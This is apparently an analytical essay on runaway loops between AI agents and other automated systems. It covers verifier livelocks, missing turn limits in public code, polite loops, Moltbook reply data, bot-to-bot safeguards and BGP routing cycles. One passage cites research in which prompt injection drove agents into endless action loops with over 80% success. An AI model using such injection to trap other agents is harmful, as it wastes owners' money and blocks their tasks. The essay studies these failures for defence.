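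The system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between users and an early version of the model for signs of extreme happiness and found them in 1,787. Of these, 3.87%, or about 69, belonged to a group in which Claude and the user explored consciousness and mutual recognition in an increasingly elated tone. That is roughly one in 3,600 of all those screened. If two copies of Claude reach this subject as regularly as the accounts suggest, it seems to be far rarer with a human partner. But most users come with a task, such as fixing a program, which could explain the difference even if people never corrected the model.

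Neither *Echoing* nor the convergence study compares agents' conversations with people's under the same conditions. Shekkizhar and colleagues think a human hotel clerk probably wouldn't have let the customer's agent take the hotel's role, which is plausible, but they didn't test this with a human clerk.

People can also prolong an exchange. Before the experiment with Ash and Flux, a user had kept two agents talking by stepping in every few messages. The researcher who told Ash to leave the server kept it answering for more than an hour by rejecting each concession and treating its continued presence as a further offence. The owner then ended the episode with one message telling Ash that the server was Ash's own. The message worked because the owner had the authority to overrule the researcher's demand, and a program could have that authority too.

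At least four other explanations fit parts of the evidence. The simplest is that many of these agents had no way to end the conversation. Without needing a person to step in, Claude ended conversations with itself after a handful of turns when it could, and the agents in *Echoing*, which also had a tool for ending conversations, nearly always completed their transactions. The lack of a way out explains the length of a conversation better than its content, since the agents in *Echoing* still lost their roles.

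Another possible explanation is the lack of a task. The bargaining agents had something to finish, whereas the copies of Claude in open-ended conversations had nothing to do except respond. Project Vend is some evidence against this explanation, because Claudius and Seymour Cash had a business to run. It would be stronger evidence if the two were neglecting customers rather than waiting for them, but no one has reported which they were doing.

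Instructions also matter, and they explain most of the exchange between Ash and Flux. The agents in that trial tended to wait unless someone had told them to continue. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely the agents used timers to pursue a goal without being told to, and by how readily they asked their owners for detailed directions instead. Even Ash, which had instructions to act autonomously, behaved this way.

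Finally, repetition may come from the way models produce text, regardless of who or what the partner is. A phrase that has occurred several times in the context becomes more likely to occur again. If this is the main cause, the conversation needs new input to interrupt the pattern, which could come from a person, a search result, an error message or a model with a different task.

One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. A model would hold the same conversation with a person, with a second model that had a concrete errand, and with a second model that had none. In half the runs, the first model could leave. If having an errand and an exit made conversations between models as short and sensible as those with a person, the human partner would matter only for providing those two things. Anthropic's 850 simulated users come closest to the condition in which the second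 model has an errand. Claude mostly made sensible choices about when to leave those conversations, even though another copy of Claude wrote the users' lines.

Newer models may behave differently, but there is little evidence. *Echoing* tested models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so its rates shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. An unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 5*, lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour compared with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That result comes from an automated audit of the model's general behaviour. It concerns what the model writes, and a model that writes less spiritual content could still reply to every goodbye.

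## Task loops inside multi-agent frameworks

Ann's and Ben's scheduling agents run on separate systems, so no single program has access to the whole exchange. In a multi-agent framework, the program that passes the messages could also count the rounds and end the exchange at a set limit. Task loops still form because developers leave the limit out or put it in the wrong place.

### A draft that never passes

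In Anthropic's customer-support example, an agent called the generator writes a draft from the product documentation. A second agent, the verifier, checks the draft's facts against the company's knowledge base, compares its tone with the brand guidelines, and makes sure that it covers every issue the customer raised.

Suppose a customer asks when a missing feature will arrive, and the documentation gives no date. The generator leaves the date out, and the verifier rejects the draft because it doesn't answer the question. The generator adds "this spring", and the verifier rejects the new draft because nothing in the documentation supports it. The generator deletes the date, which restores the first draft, and the verifier rejects it again for the same reason as before. A reply that there is no date yet would end the loop, but only if the generator produced it and the verifier accepted it as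 an answer.

This is a livelock, in which every participant keeps acting but the system as a whole makes no progress. In a deadlock, the participants wait for each other and nothing happens. A livelock may be harder to notice than a deadlock because the system still looks busy.

Vague criteria cause the opposite problem. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether a draft is good will approve whatever it gets. Precise criteria make the check useful, but they can conflict with each other.

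For the first few rounds, a livelock looks just like slow progress. Suppose 95% of customer requests are ordinary and each draft for them has a 50% chance of passing, while no draft can pass for the other 5%. After five rejections, about 63% of the requests still open are impossible. After ten, about 98% are. A limit of five drafts would cut off about 3% of the ordinary requests, and a limit of ten would cut off about 0.1%. Anthropic recommends combining such a limit with a fallback, such as passing the case to a person.

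### A request that nobody keeps

In a handoff, one agent transfers a task to another and stops working on it. Suppose a customer writes that an app crashed during payment and charged her twice. The billing agent has instructions to send anything about crashes to the technical agent, which has instructions to send anything about charges to billing. The billing agent hands the request over because it mentions a crash, and the technical agent hands it back because it mentions a double charge. The request keeps circulating, like the mail that Ben forwarded between his office and home accounts, and neither agent works on it.

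Two agents with fixed rules would hand a request back and forth forever. LLM agents might recognise the loop if the history they receive shows the earlier handoffs. If the framework passes on only the customer's message, every handoff looks like the first. Having a coordinating agent assign the work doesn't necessarily help, since it can take the request back from each specialist and send it to the other.

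Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint from a user of the CrewAI framework about an infinite loop that appeared when agents were allowed to delegate. One complaint shows that the problem can occur in practice, but not how common it is.

### Notes that call for more notes

Anthropic gives the example of a research system whose agents share a store of notes. One agent reads academic literature, another industry reports, a third patents and a fourth the news. The literature agent records the name of an important researcher. The industry agent reads the note, looks up her company and records what it finds. The literature agent then searches for the company's publications. This is how the store is meant to be used, but it becomes a loop when follow-ups keep prompting more follow-ups without bringing the agents closer to an answer.

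If each of the four agents wrote a follow-up to every note by the others, the notes would multiply as fast as the messages among four responders on a mailing list.

Anthropic distinguishes this loop from duplicated work and from agents overwriting each other's notes. Programmers have standard fixes for those problems, such as locking a file while one agent writes to it. The loop comes from how the agents respond to what they read, so it can continue even if every note is saved correctly. The guide suggests ending the work after a fixed time, after several rounds without new findings, or when a designated agent decides the store contains a good enough answer. The second condition is hard to apply to this loop, because every follow-up looks like a new finding until something judges whether it adds anything.

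### Limits that miss the loop

Most frameworks can limit how long agents run. The OpenAI Agents SDK stops with an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns, and LangChain and CrewAI have similar caps. In LangGraph, developers describe a workflow as a graph of connected steps, and a recursion limit restricts how many steps one run can take. AutoGen can also end a conversation when a message meets a condition, such as containing an agreed stop phrase. However, an agent that never considers the job finished won't write the phrase, and one that quotes its instructions might end the conversation too early.

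A cap stops a loop only if it applies to the path that repeats. Hou and colleagues give the example of a cap on an agent that runs inside a larger cycle of drafting and evaluation. Suppose the generator may take ten turns on each draft. It uses four and returns a draft, which the verifier rejects. The program then resets the turn count to zero and starts the generator again. If this repeats, the generator never reaches its cap, and the number of drafts has no limit.

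Limits on nested loops also multiply. If a program allows ten drafts, ten turns on each draft and ten attempts at the tool call in each turn, it permits up to 1,000 attempts, even though each limit looks modest on its own.

With a cap in the right place, an agent that would otherwise loop forever stops, and the run fails. Hou and colleagues cite another user's report of a LangGraph agent that kept looping until it hit the recursion limit. The limit saved the owner money, but the task remained unfinished.

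### Searching code for missing limits

Hou and colleagues looked for such gaps in public code. They define an infinite agentic loop as a path that repeatedly triggers models, tools, agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. A case counts if nothing in the code would reliably stop the loop, even if the program has never run out of control.

The tool IAL-Scan analyses programs without running them. It first lists the model calls, tool calls, loops, exits and limits in the code, as well as the places where text accumulates from one round to the next. Many loops are not obvious in the code. In LangGraph, one line can connect a first step to a second, and another line elsewhere can connect the second back to the first, though neither line looks like a loop. IAL-Scan therefore uses built-in descriptions of how eight frameworks behave to fill in the hidden connections.

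It then combines everything into a graph and looks for groups of steps in which every step can lead to every other, because these contain a path that can repeat. For each group, it identifies what determines whether the path repeats, such as a counter, a model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether a limit applies to that decision or to the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.

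The code that connects Bisheng, the project with the unlimited web searches, to a model from Moonshot shows how this works. Its main loop continues as long as the finish reason for the model's reply is "tool calls". In each round, the code goes through the list of requested tools and adds any web search to the history. If the request is for any other tool, a "break" command ends the pass through the list but not the main loop. The finish reason is still "tool calls", so the code calls the model again with the same history, and the model may well make the same request.

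IAL-Scan detects the repeated model call, the growing history and the exit. It reports a missing limit because only the model's output can trigger the exit. A cap on the agent's turns probably wouldn't help, since the framework treats the entire loop as a single model call.

The researchers applied the tool to 6,549 Python repositories with at least one star on GitHub. It found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74 findings. Two of the researchers reviewed the findings independently and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the repositories. The other six did have an effective limit, but in a place where the tool had not recognised it. The confirmed cases were:

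| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or rejected output | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Chat between several agents without a cap on turns | 14 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the process | 7 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

Only the 14 chats are clearly loops between agents, though some of the other cases may be too. The code samples in the paper all show single programs. One is from a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns nothing usable, the code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the history and tries again, with no limit on attempts.

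### Loops that the code doesn't show

Hou and colleagues exclude agents that keep working without progress if the problem isn't visible in the structure of the code. The tool would therefore miss Ann's and Ben's agents, whose programs contain no cycle until somebody connects them. Its support for stopping rules that depend on outside data is limited, so it could easily misjudge a shared store in a separate database. A generator and a verifier with conflicting criteria pass the check if the program caps their rounds, even when every round is useless.

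The 0.7% share is therefore a minimum. The researchers looked for missed cases by reviewing alerts from two other methods based on language models, and found seven more loops. However, they had run those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate, so the check could not find missed loops in the other 6,285. GPT-5.5's filtering also varied, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases in two repeats of the analysis.

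The 68 cases are places where a loop could run without limit, and the study doesn't estimate how often one does. In Bisheng's code, for example, the model may normally stop generating search requests after a few rounds.

An attacker could make such a loop more likely with ordinary input, for example a document that causes a tool to fail every time. Shapira and colleagues cite research in which prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an agent reads, induced endless action loops with a success rate of over 80%.

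### Repetition in recorded runs

Researchers can also study task loops by reading records of what agents did. MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, has two relevant categories, step repetition and being unaware of termination. The checklist in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines step repetition as needlessly redoing completed steps without new context, and being unaware of termination as failing to recognise that the conditions for stopping have been met.

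*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that step repetition accounts for 15.7% of failures and missed termination for 12.4%. It presents these figures as results from its own agents, but they are identical to MAST's published shares and probably come from there. MAST's shares have also changed between revisions, so *Maat* (2026), a paper on checking agents' work at each handoff, omits the figures for individual failures.

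Together, the two categories make up about 28% of failures, but this doesn't mean that 28% of runs contain a loop. MAST classes both as problems in how an agent carries out its work, separately from misalignment between agents. A single agent can repeat itself or miss the end of a task, so the 28% includes other kinds of repetition as well as task loops. Stopping too early is a separate category that accounts for 6.2% of failures, and a tighter limit on rounds could increase that share.

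Repetition isn't always a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports that agents running on Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of their successful runs and 59% of their failed ones. The paper suggests that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem. A verifier, for example, has good reason to run the same tests after every correction. An alarm that went off at every repeated step would interrupt a lot of useful work.

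*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, as MAST defines it, presupposes a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent has its own context. This may be true of the MAST category, since Cemri and colleagues derived it from systems whose agents shared a coordinator and a workspace, but agents with separate contexts can still loop. Ann's and Ben's agents, for example, can keep thanking each other even though each has its own context.

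### Polite loops

Two agents can also get stuck without repeating their words. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) describes "polite loops", in which each message is fluent and relevant, but the other agent rejects it and the next message tries the same approach in new words.

In their experiment, three agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro each drafted a sales message and then voted on which to send. The recipient, called the Gatekeeper, played a sceptical research executive at a crypto fund. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its replies, but fixed text patterns decided whether it agreed to a meeting. In half of the 30 runs, a message succeeded if it mentioned pressure on the fund's analysts and also offered extra research capacity. The agents didn't know these patterns. The researchers tried three versions of the sales team, with five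 runs each:

| Sales team | Meetings | Polite loops | Median model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents using mainstream sales tactics | 0 | 5 | 24 |
| With written business rules and a strategy agent | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| With a reviewer and a format check as well | 2 | 3 | 32 |

All three successes came with the first message and took seven or eight model calls. A rule stopped the other 12 runs at the fourth message. It applied after at least three rejections in a row, if the Gatekeeper's latest response indicated repetition or growing irritation. The study therefore can't show how long the agents would have continued or whether they would eventually have found the right approach.

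The Gatekeeper also checked for repeated wording. It would have reported stagnation if a message and the previous one shared at least 72% of all the distinct words they contained, but this didn't happen in any of the 30 runs. The agents changed their wording enough to pass this check while making offers that the Gatekeeper kept rejecting.

In the other 15 runs, the Gatekeeper asked the agents to follow a link to a non-disclosure agreement, which their rules prohibited. They refused, and the exchange stalled every time. Five runs ended there. In the other ten, the software erased the agents' conversation history and sent a fixed message, and the Gatekeeper then agreed to a meeting. In five of those ten, a model had first written a message, but it failed an automatic check, so the software sent the fixed one instead.

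Nakatsu and Wang conclude that their recovery procedure works where steering by language models alone does not. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the five runs without recovery ended as soon as the software detected the problem, so those agents had no further chance to solve it. The researchers also acknowledge that they wrote the fixed message to satisfy the Gatekeeper's rules. They didn't test that message without erasing the history, or test erasing the history and letting the agents continue, so the effect of erasing it is unknown.

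### The $47,000 story

Articles about runaway agents often repeat a story about two agents that talked to each other for eleven days and cost their owner $47,000. In Okodi's version, *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, a system of four agents did market research for users. One agent wrote analyses and another checked them. Whenever the checking agent asked for more detail, the first agent expanded its text, which gave the checking agent more to question. The monitoring software showed nothing wrong, because every request succeeded.

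Okodi and RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* both attribute the story to an engineer named Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* credits a 2025 account by GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product for this kind of problem. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* tells it in the first person, so a reader could mistake it for a second incident. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* dates the events to November 2025 and says the sum appears genuine, but it found no named victim or conventional incident report. It also notes that the accounts appear to share one original author, so the number of retellings adds little to the evidence. Okodi and PolicyLayer have a commercial interest in the story, since both offer or are building tools to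 prevent such failures.

The accounts differ in their details. Okodi says that somebody discovered the loop from an invoice, while RapidFlow Automation says that the team checked a dashboard. PolicyLayer calls the two agents Analyzer and Verifier, but Okodi says that the original account didn't name them and that his own names are illustrative. The costs for the four weeks were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658 of the reported $47,000. Okodi attributes the rest to infrastructure and computing, whereas RapidFlow Automation describes the full amount as a bill for model use.

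The dates are also hard to reconcile with the costs. If the loop ran for eleven days and ended with the fourth week, it began in the middle of the third, so it can't explain the sevenfold rise in costs from the first week to the second. A single long conversation doesn't fit the figures either. If it ran at a steady pace and the agents re-read everything at each turn, its weekly costs over four weeks would have a ratio of about 1:3:5:7. The reported ratio is about 1:7:49:145. Growing use of the system or several loops at once could account for the difference, but the retellings don't establish whether either did.

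The sum is not absurd, since one conversation that fills a million-token window can cost about $10,000 without caching. But the story is unverified, and it is mainly useful for showing how corrections can keep a loop going. Suppose the checking agent raises one objection for every ten new sentences. If the other agent answers each objection with five sentences, each objection leads to half an objection on average, and the exchange eventually stops. With ten sentences per answer, the number of objections stays the same each round. With twenty, it doubles each round, even though the agents exchange only one message at a time.

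## Loops between agents of different owners on open platforms

Ann and Ben each see only part of what happens between their scheduling agents. Ann's log contains the messages from both sides, but only her own agent's tool calls and timers. If Ben's agent keeps reopening a settled question, she can't tell whether Ben told it to or it lost its record of the answer.

Each owner also pays only part of the cost. The 1,000-turn conversation in the earlier example costs $400 without caching, and each agent does about half the reading, so Ann and Ben would pay about $200 each. If both had set a spending alert at $300, neither would receive an alert.

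No turn limit covers both agents unless their owners agree on one. Either owner can still end the exchange alone, but one owner's limit applies only to what that owner's software treats as a single conversation. If Ann's agent stops after 20 turns and Ben's agent then writes under a new subject line, Ann's count may start again from zero.

Ann's agent may have no indication that it is writing to a program. Ben's agent uses Ben's address and can write as fluently as he does, so Ann's agent may treat every message as one from a person who expects an answer.

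### Shallow threads on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides a public record of how agents with different owners respond to each other. Most of these exchanges are short, with shallow threads both in the site's first week and in larger datasets collected later.

By 2 February 2026, five days after it opened, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) collected the site's public posts and comments up to 31 July and found only 183,565 active accounts, of which 45,507 had written a comment. These commenters wrote 17.7 million comments, or about 390 each, compared with about 62 per commenter on the human forum Reddit over six months of 2008.

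Few of these comments led to a conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that 6.5% of comments got a reply. Of the 11.25 million comments in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), 93.4% answered a post rather than another comment. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 519,297 threads from roughly the first 40 days, each with at least one comment. In 85.6% of them, no comment received a reply, and only 0.5% reached a third level.

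Eziz also looked for pairs of agents that answered each other in the first week. About 1% of the pairs did, and their median exchange was two messages long, one from each agent.

On similar subjects, people reply to each other's comments much more often than agents do. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compares five Moltbook communities with matching ones on Reddit. On average, 66.3% of Reddit comments were replies to other comments, compared with 6.4% on Moltbook. The gap was at least 43 percentage points in every pair.

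The Moltbook figures for nested replies may be somewhat too low. The site's API doesn't return long comment threads in full, so crawlers miss some nested replies, and Zerhoudi and colleagues went back to 7,243 busy posts to collect more of them. The missing replies are unlikely to explain the gap with Reddit. Even if the crawl behind the 93.4% figure had collected only one nested reply in four, nested replies would make up about 22% of comments, still far below Reddit's share.

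Busy threads grow wider rather than deeper. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) estimates that a thread's depth grows as the number of comments to the power of 0.1, so a thread with ten times as many comments is about 1.26 times as deep. If replies came at random with a gain of 1, depth would grow as the square root of the number of comments, and the larger thread would be about 3.2 times as deep.

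One exception is a chain 47 levels deep, found by Zerhoudi and colleagues. If every comment had the first-week gain of 0.154, half a million threads would practically never produce such a chain, so whatever wrote it must have replied far more reliably than the average agent. It could have been two agents replying to each other or one agent replying to itself.

The site's heaviest traffic looks more like flooding than a loop. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that 0.16% of posts drew 52.8% of all comments, and that a handful of bots dominated these threads with short, formulaic replies. *MoltGraph* (2026), by contrast, describes "highly reactive interaction loops" that help to shape the site, and counts 4,332 comments on 11 posts in one community. But volume alone doesn't establish a loop, because a single script that answered each post hundreds of times would produce the same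 count.

### Why replies go unanswered

Moltbook's agents are coupled because they can read and answer each other, but most exchanges end almost immediately. For a loop to continue on a forum, an agent has to return to the thread, find the reply among other new content, and answer it. If each step succeeded half the time, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, even if the agents had no instructions to stop.

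According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents fail to return to their own threads because of their instructions. An OpenClaw agent that joins Moltbook downloads a checklist from the site and works through it. Since early February, it has done this every 30 minutes. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for reading replies to the agent's own posts, and over the whole study period 91.4% of agents that posted never commented in their own threads. The new version made these replies the first priority. In the next four days, agents commented in 12.7% of their own threads, compared with 13.1% before, so the missing step may not have been the main cause, though four days is a short test.

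The checklist can't explain the behavior of every account either. The most active of the long-lasting accounts had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, so it was evidently running some other program.

Competition among posts for attention also lowers a loop's gain. After the site shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, the share of posts that drew any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a surge in posts that comments did not keep up with. More frequent visits would normally speed up a loop, but here they also gave every agent more posts to choose from.

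Three days later, Moltbook limited new agents to 20 comments in their first 24 hours and also capped posts and new communities. The average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Among agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped acting more than two days before the data end, and a loop can't continue with an agent that has left.

None of these before-and-after comparisons has a control group, and large numbers of agents were joining at the same time. Eziz's rival explanations, such as the site's ranking of posts, remain possible. Di Ciocco and colleagues point out that outsiders generally don't know which models, prompts or memory systems the owners use. The evidence that replies are rare is therefore much better than the evidence about why they are rare.

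The gain may be higher in private channels. An email or direct message goes to a particular agent and can wake it immediately, without competing for a place in a feed. Ann's and Ben's agents could answer every email from each other even if they ignored nearly everything on Moltbook.

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of LLM agents with different owners caught in a long loop. Ash and Flux had the same owner, and the unverified $47,000 story is about agents within one system. The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that such loops are rare, because private exchanges leave no public archive and an owner who sees only half of a modest bill has little reason to write about it.

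### Rules against bots triggering bots

Some older platforms prevent loops by stopping one program from triggering another. On GitHub, a workflow is a series of automatic steps that starts after an event, such as a developer uploading code. A workflow that uploads code could therefore start itself again.

GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* describes a safeguard against loops. Most events that a workflow causes using its built-in credential, GITHUB_TOKEN, don't start another workflow. For example, if one workflow uses this credential to label new bug reports, a second workflow that normally runs whenever a label is added won't start.

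The rule has exceptions. If a workflow opens or updates a pull request with the built-in credential, GitHub creates the resulting runs but holds them until a person with write access approves them. Two types of event that developers use to start workflows on purpose always trigger runs. A developer can also avoid the rule by giving the workflow a personal access token, and the same label then triggers the second workflow. GitHub warns developers who do this not to create recursive runs, because those runs use up paid capacity.

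Chat services have often left it to bot authors to check whether a message comes from another bot. *A Guide to Discord Bots*, a community tutorial, has readers make their bots ignore all such messages so that two bots don't answer each other endlessly. Discord marks bot accounts, so the check takes only one condition in the code.

Telegram enforced the rule itself. According to its *Bots FAQ*, still in force in January 2026, no bot could see another bot's messages, whatever its settings, so a careless author could not create a loop this way.

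Such a ban does little harm when bots only need to talk to people, but it blocks useful exchanges between bots as well as endless ones. Under Telegram's old rule, Ann's and Ben's agents could not have arranged a meeting there, even though doing so takes only two messages.

### Letting bots talk

Telegram has since allowed bots to message each other. Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication* describes a mode that bot owners can switch on. In private chats, both bots need the mode on. In a group, only one of them needs it, provided that the message is a direct reply or a command addressed to the other bot.

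Telegram warns that this can create infinite reply loops and requires exchanges between bots to end predictably. It recommends ignoring duplicates and limiting the rate, depth and duration of exchanges. Bot authors have to build these safeguards themselves, and if two of them don't, their bots can now enter a loop that the old rule would have prevented.

Some bots still ignore commands from other bots by default. Rose, a bot for Telegram groups, does so unless someone changes a setting, which can allow commands from either all bots or only those that are administrators. Rose's *Bot To Bot* gives automation and AI bots as reasons to change the setting.

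The agent software OpenClaw instead limits how fast two bots can exchange messages. According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, the default limit is 20 messages in 60 seconds. If two bots exceed that, the software suppresses the pair for the next 60 seconds. Two agents that each took 4.55 seconds to reply, the median on Moltbook, would exchange about 13 messages a minute, or about 19,000 a day, without ever reaching the limit. OpenClaw acknowledges that slower exchanges can continue.

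The limit also depends on the chat service to identify bots. On Telegram, a bot can post in the name of a channel, and the message then doesn't show the bot as its author. The limit never applies to two bots that only post this way.

OpenClaw has a stricter rule for groups of agents that it runs itself. One incoming message can set off at most 4 rounds and 32 agent turns. OpenClaw can enforce this limit because it starts every turn. When agents have different owners, often only the service that carries their messages can count what both sides send.

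### Labels and identity for agents

Mail's Auto-Submitted field lets a responder identify messages sent by a program. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) was designed for exchanges in which at least one side is an agent. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes it as an open standard for independent agents that may have no information about each other's internal state.

Each A2A message has a role, either "user" or "agent". According to notes on the protocol by Lossless Group, "user" means the client and "agent" means the server. If Ann's agent contacts Ben's to request a meeting, its message has the role "user", whether or not Ann knows about the request. The role field therefore doesn't identify automatic messages.

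A2A also has final states for tasks, such as canceled or rejected, which show both programs explicitly that the work is over. But a message doesn't have to belong to a task, so Ann's agent could still send its thanks separately and receive thanks in return.

Even an exact copy of the label that marks mail as automatic would help little here, because scheduling agents have to answer each other's automatic messages. A more useful label would show whether the sender still needs an answer, or how many automatic messages the agents have exchanged since a person last wrote.

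The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started its work on agents with identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how identity standards and good practice can apply to agents. NIST published the draft on 5 February and invited comments until 2 April. On 17 February, NIST (2026) announced a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes listening sessions from April and a request for information on agent security. These early steps towards standards don't yet give programmers a rule to implement like the one in Moore's standard for mail.

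A verified identity could still make existing safeguards work better. If a support system used one identity for all its tickets, a responder could recognise that it had already answered that system, even when each ticket came from a new address. This would help Ann's and Ben's agents less, because they already recognise each other's addresses and have a reason to reply.

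## Whether any single component is at fault

One argument holds that no single component is at fault when Ann's and Ben's vacation responders fill both mailboxes with notes. Each component meets its specification, but together they prevent something everyone wanted, such as a usable mailbox.

The first premise depends on what counts as the specification, which could be the owner's instruction, a published standard, or the owner's purpose. Ben's responder follows his instruction to answer every message, but Moore's mail standard forbids that. Its fortieth note to Ann also does not serve Ben's purpose of letting her know he is away.

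The second premise, that everyone wanted the property the loop violated, usually holds for reply loops, since nobody wants agents to thank each other endlessly. It is weaker when agents undo each other's work, as some Wikipedia bots did, because the agents' owners may want different versions of a page. They may agree only that the page should stop changing.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because two programs can follow a wrong specification, and a program that meets its specification might still have been able to prevent the loop. Internet routing comes close to a convincing example, which would need reasonable specifications and components that could not prevent the loop without giving up something their owners may legitimately want.

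### Three networks that never settle

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, which exchange routing information through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which destinations it can reach and by what path. The neighbours rank the available paths by their own criteria, such as cost or a contract. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) examines whether such separate rankings allow a stable choice of routes. One of its examples, BAD GADGET, has four networks and a destination, and no choice of routes is stable for all four. *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) describes a smaller version with three networks.

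Call the networks A, B and C. Each has a direct link to the destination, but A prefers to send its traffic through B, B prefers to go through C, and C prefers to go through A. A network can use such a detour only while the neighbour itself delivers directly, because the networks hide all longer routes from each other. Suppose C starts on its detour through A while A and B use their direct links. The routes then change as follows:

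| Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A switches to the route through B | B delivers directly |
| 2 | C returns to its direct link | A no longer delivers directly |
| 3 | B switches to the route through C | C now delivers directly |
| 4 | A returns to its direct link | B no longer delivers directly |
| 5 | C switches to the route through A | A delivers directly again |
| 6 | B returns to its direct link | C no longer delivers directly |

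After the sixth step, all three networks are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. Each change triggers one more change, so the gain is 1, as in Ann and Ben's loop.

Changing the order of the steps doesn't help, because no stable arrangement exists. In a stable arrangement, each network would take its detour exactly when the next network used its direct link. The choices would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks. Four networks with the same kind of preference could alternate, although unlucky timing might keep them from ever reaching a stable arrangement.

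Each preference is harmless by itself. If B and C always used their direct links, A would switch to the route through B and stay there. BGP is designed to let each network rank its own routes, so none of the three has broken a rule.

Any of them could end the cycle by always using its direct link. If A did this, C would settle on its detour through A, and B would stay on its direct link. But A would then be giving up an available route through B that it prefers. The three positions are identical, so there is no technical reason for A to do this rather than B or C. Ben's responder, by contrast, could stop after one note without Ben losing anything.

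BGP could forbid such preferences, but this would greatly limit how networks choose routes. Feamster and colleagues show that if networks may rank routes independently and hide any route from any neighbour, guaranteeing stability effectively requires them to prefer shorter paths to longer ones. A network could then no longer choose a longer route because it was cheaper.

Feamster and colleagues describe less restrictive conditions from earlier work by Gao and Rexford, who proved that routing is stable if networks treat each neighbour as a customer, a provider or a peer and observe certain limits on rankings and connections. These limits match common practice, but they don't suit every contract. In 2001, the network PSINet ended its direct exchange of traffic with AboveNet. AboveNet then paid a third network, Verio, to carry traffic to and from PSINet's customers only. Under Gao and Rexford's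 conditions, Verio would have had to prefer AboveNet's routes for other destinations as well.

The example proves that reasonable preferences can be impossible to satisfy together, but not that this happens often. Griffin and colleagues wrote in 2002 that nobody knew whether such conflicts had caused any of the instability engineers had observed on the internet.

### Features that interfere with each other

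Telephone engineers met the problem early, when computer-controlled exchanges let them add optional features to the basic service. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature interaction as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in determining the system's overall behavior.

One of her examples is a mobility service for office workers. A worker's office phone forwards every call to the service, which forwards it to wherever the worker is. This works until the worker's schedule places them in the office. The service then forwards the call to the office phone, which forwards it back to the service.

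Another example is a phone feature that waits until two people's phones are both free, then calls first the subscriber and then the other person. If a call fails, the feature tries again shortly afterwards. Suppose two colleagues activate it at about the same time to reach each other. When both phones become free, the two copies start calling at once, and each ties up a phone that the other needs. Both fail, wait equally long and collide again, although the phones are idle between attempts. The two copies of the same program are in a livelock, even though either would have worked alone.

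Designers can't forbid all interactions, because some are useful. Zave complains that most of the research literature treats them all as bad. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is working at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should go on to Carol's phone. But if Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary and Alice is borrowing his office, Alice's calls should stop at Bob's phone. The settings are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the system was working correctly.

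A real forwarding loop shows how blame can be divided. In *Is Concurrent Call Forwarding Possible?*, Kantor (1996) recalls a new telephone exchange at the University of California, San Diego, in 1986. The exchange could handle two extensions that forwarded to each other. But if A forwarded to B, B to C and C back to A, a call to A made the whole exchange stop responding. The university then limited forwarding to a single step, which would have blocked the useful chain from Alice through Bob to Carol.

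Each of the three settings was harmless on its own, but the phone exchange was clearly at fault. A few odd settings shouldn't disable everyone's phone, and the exchange's programmers had evidently thought of loops, since it could handle one between two extensions. The account is a recollection from ten years later, though it comes from someone at the university.

### Perrow and Leveson

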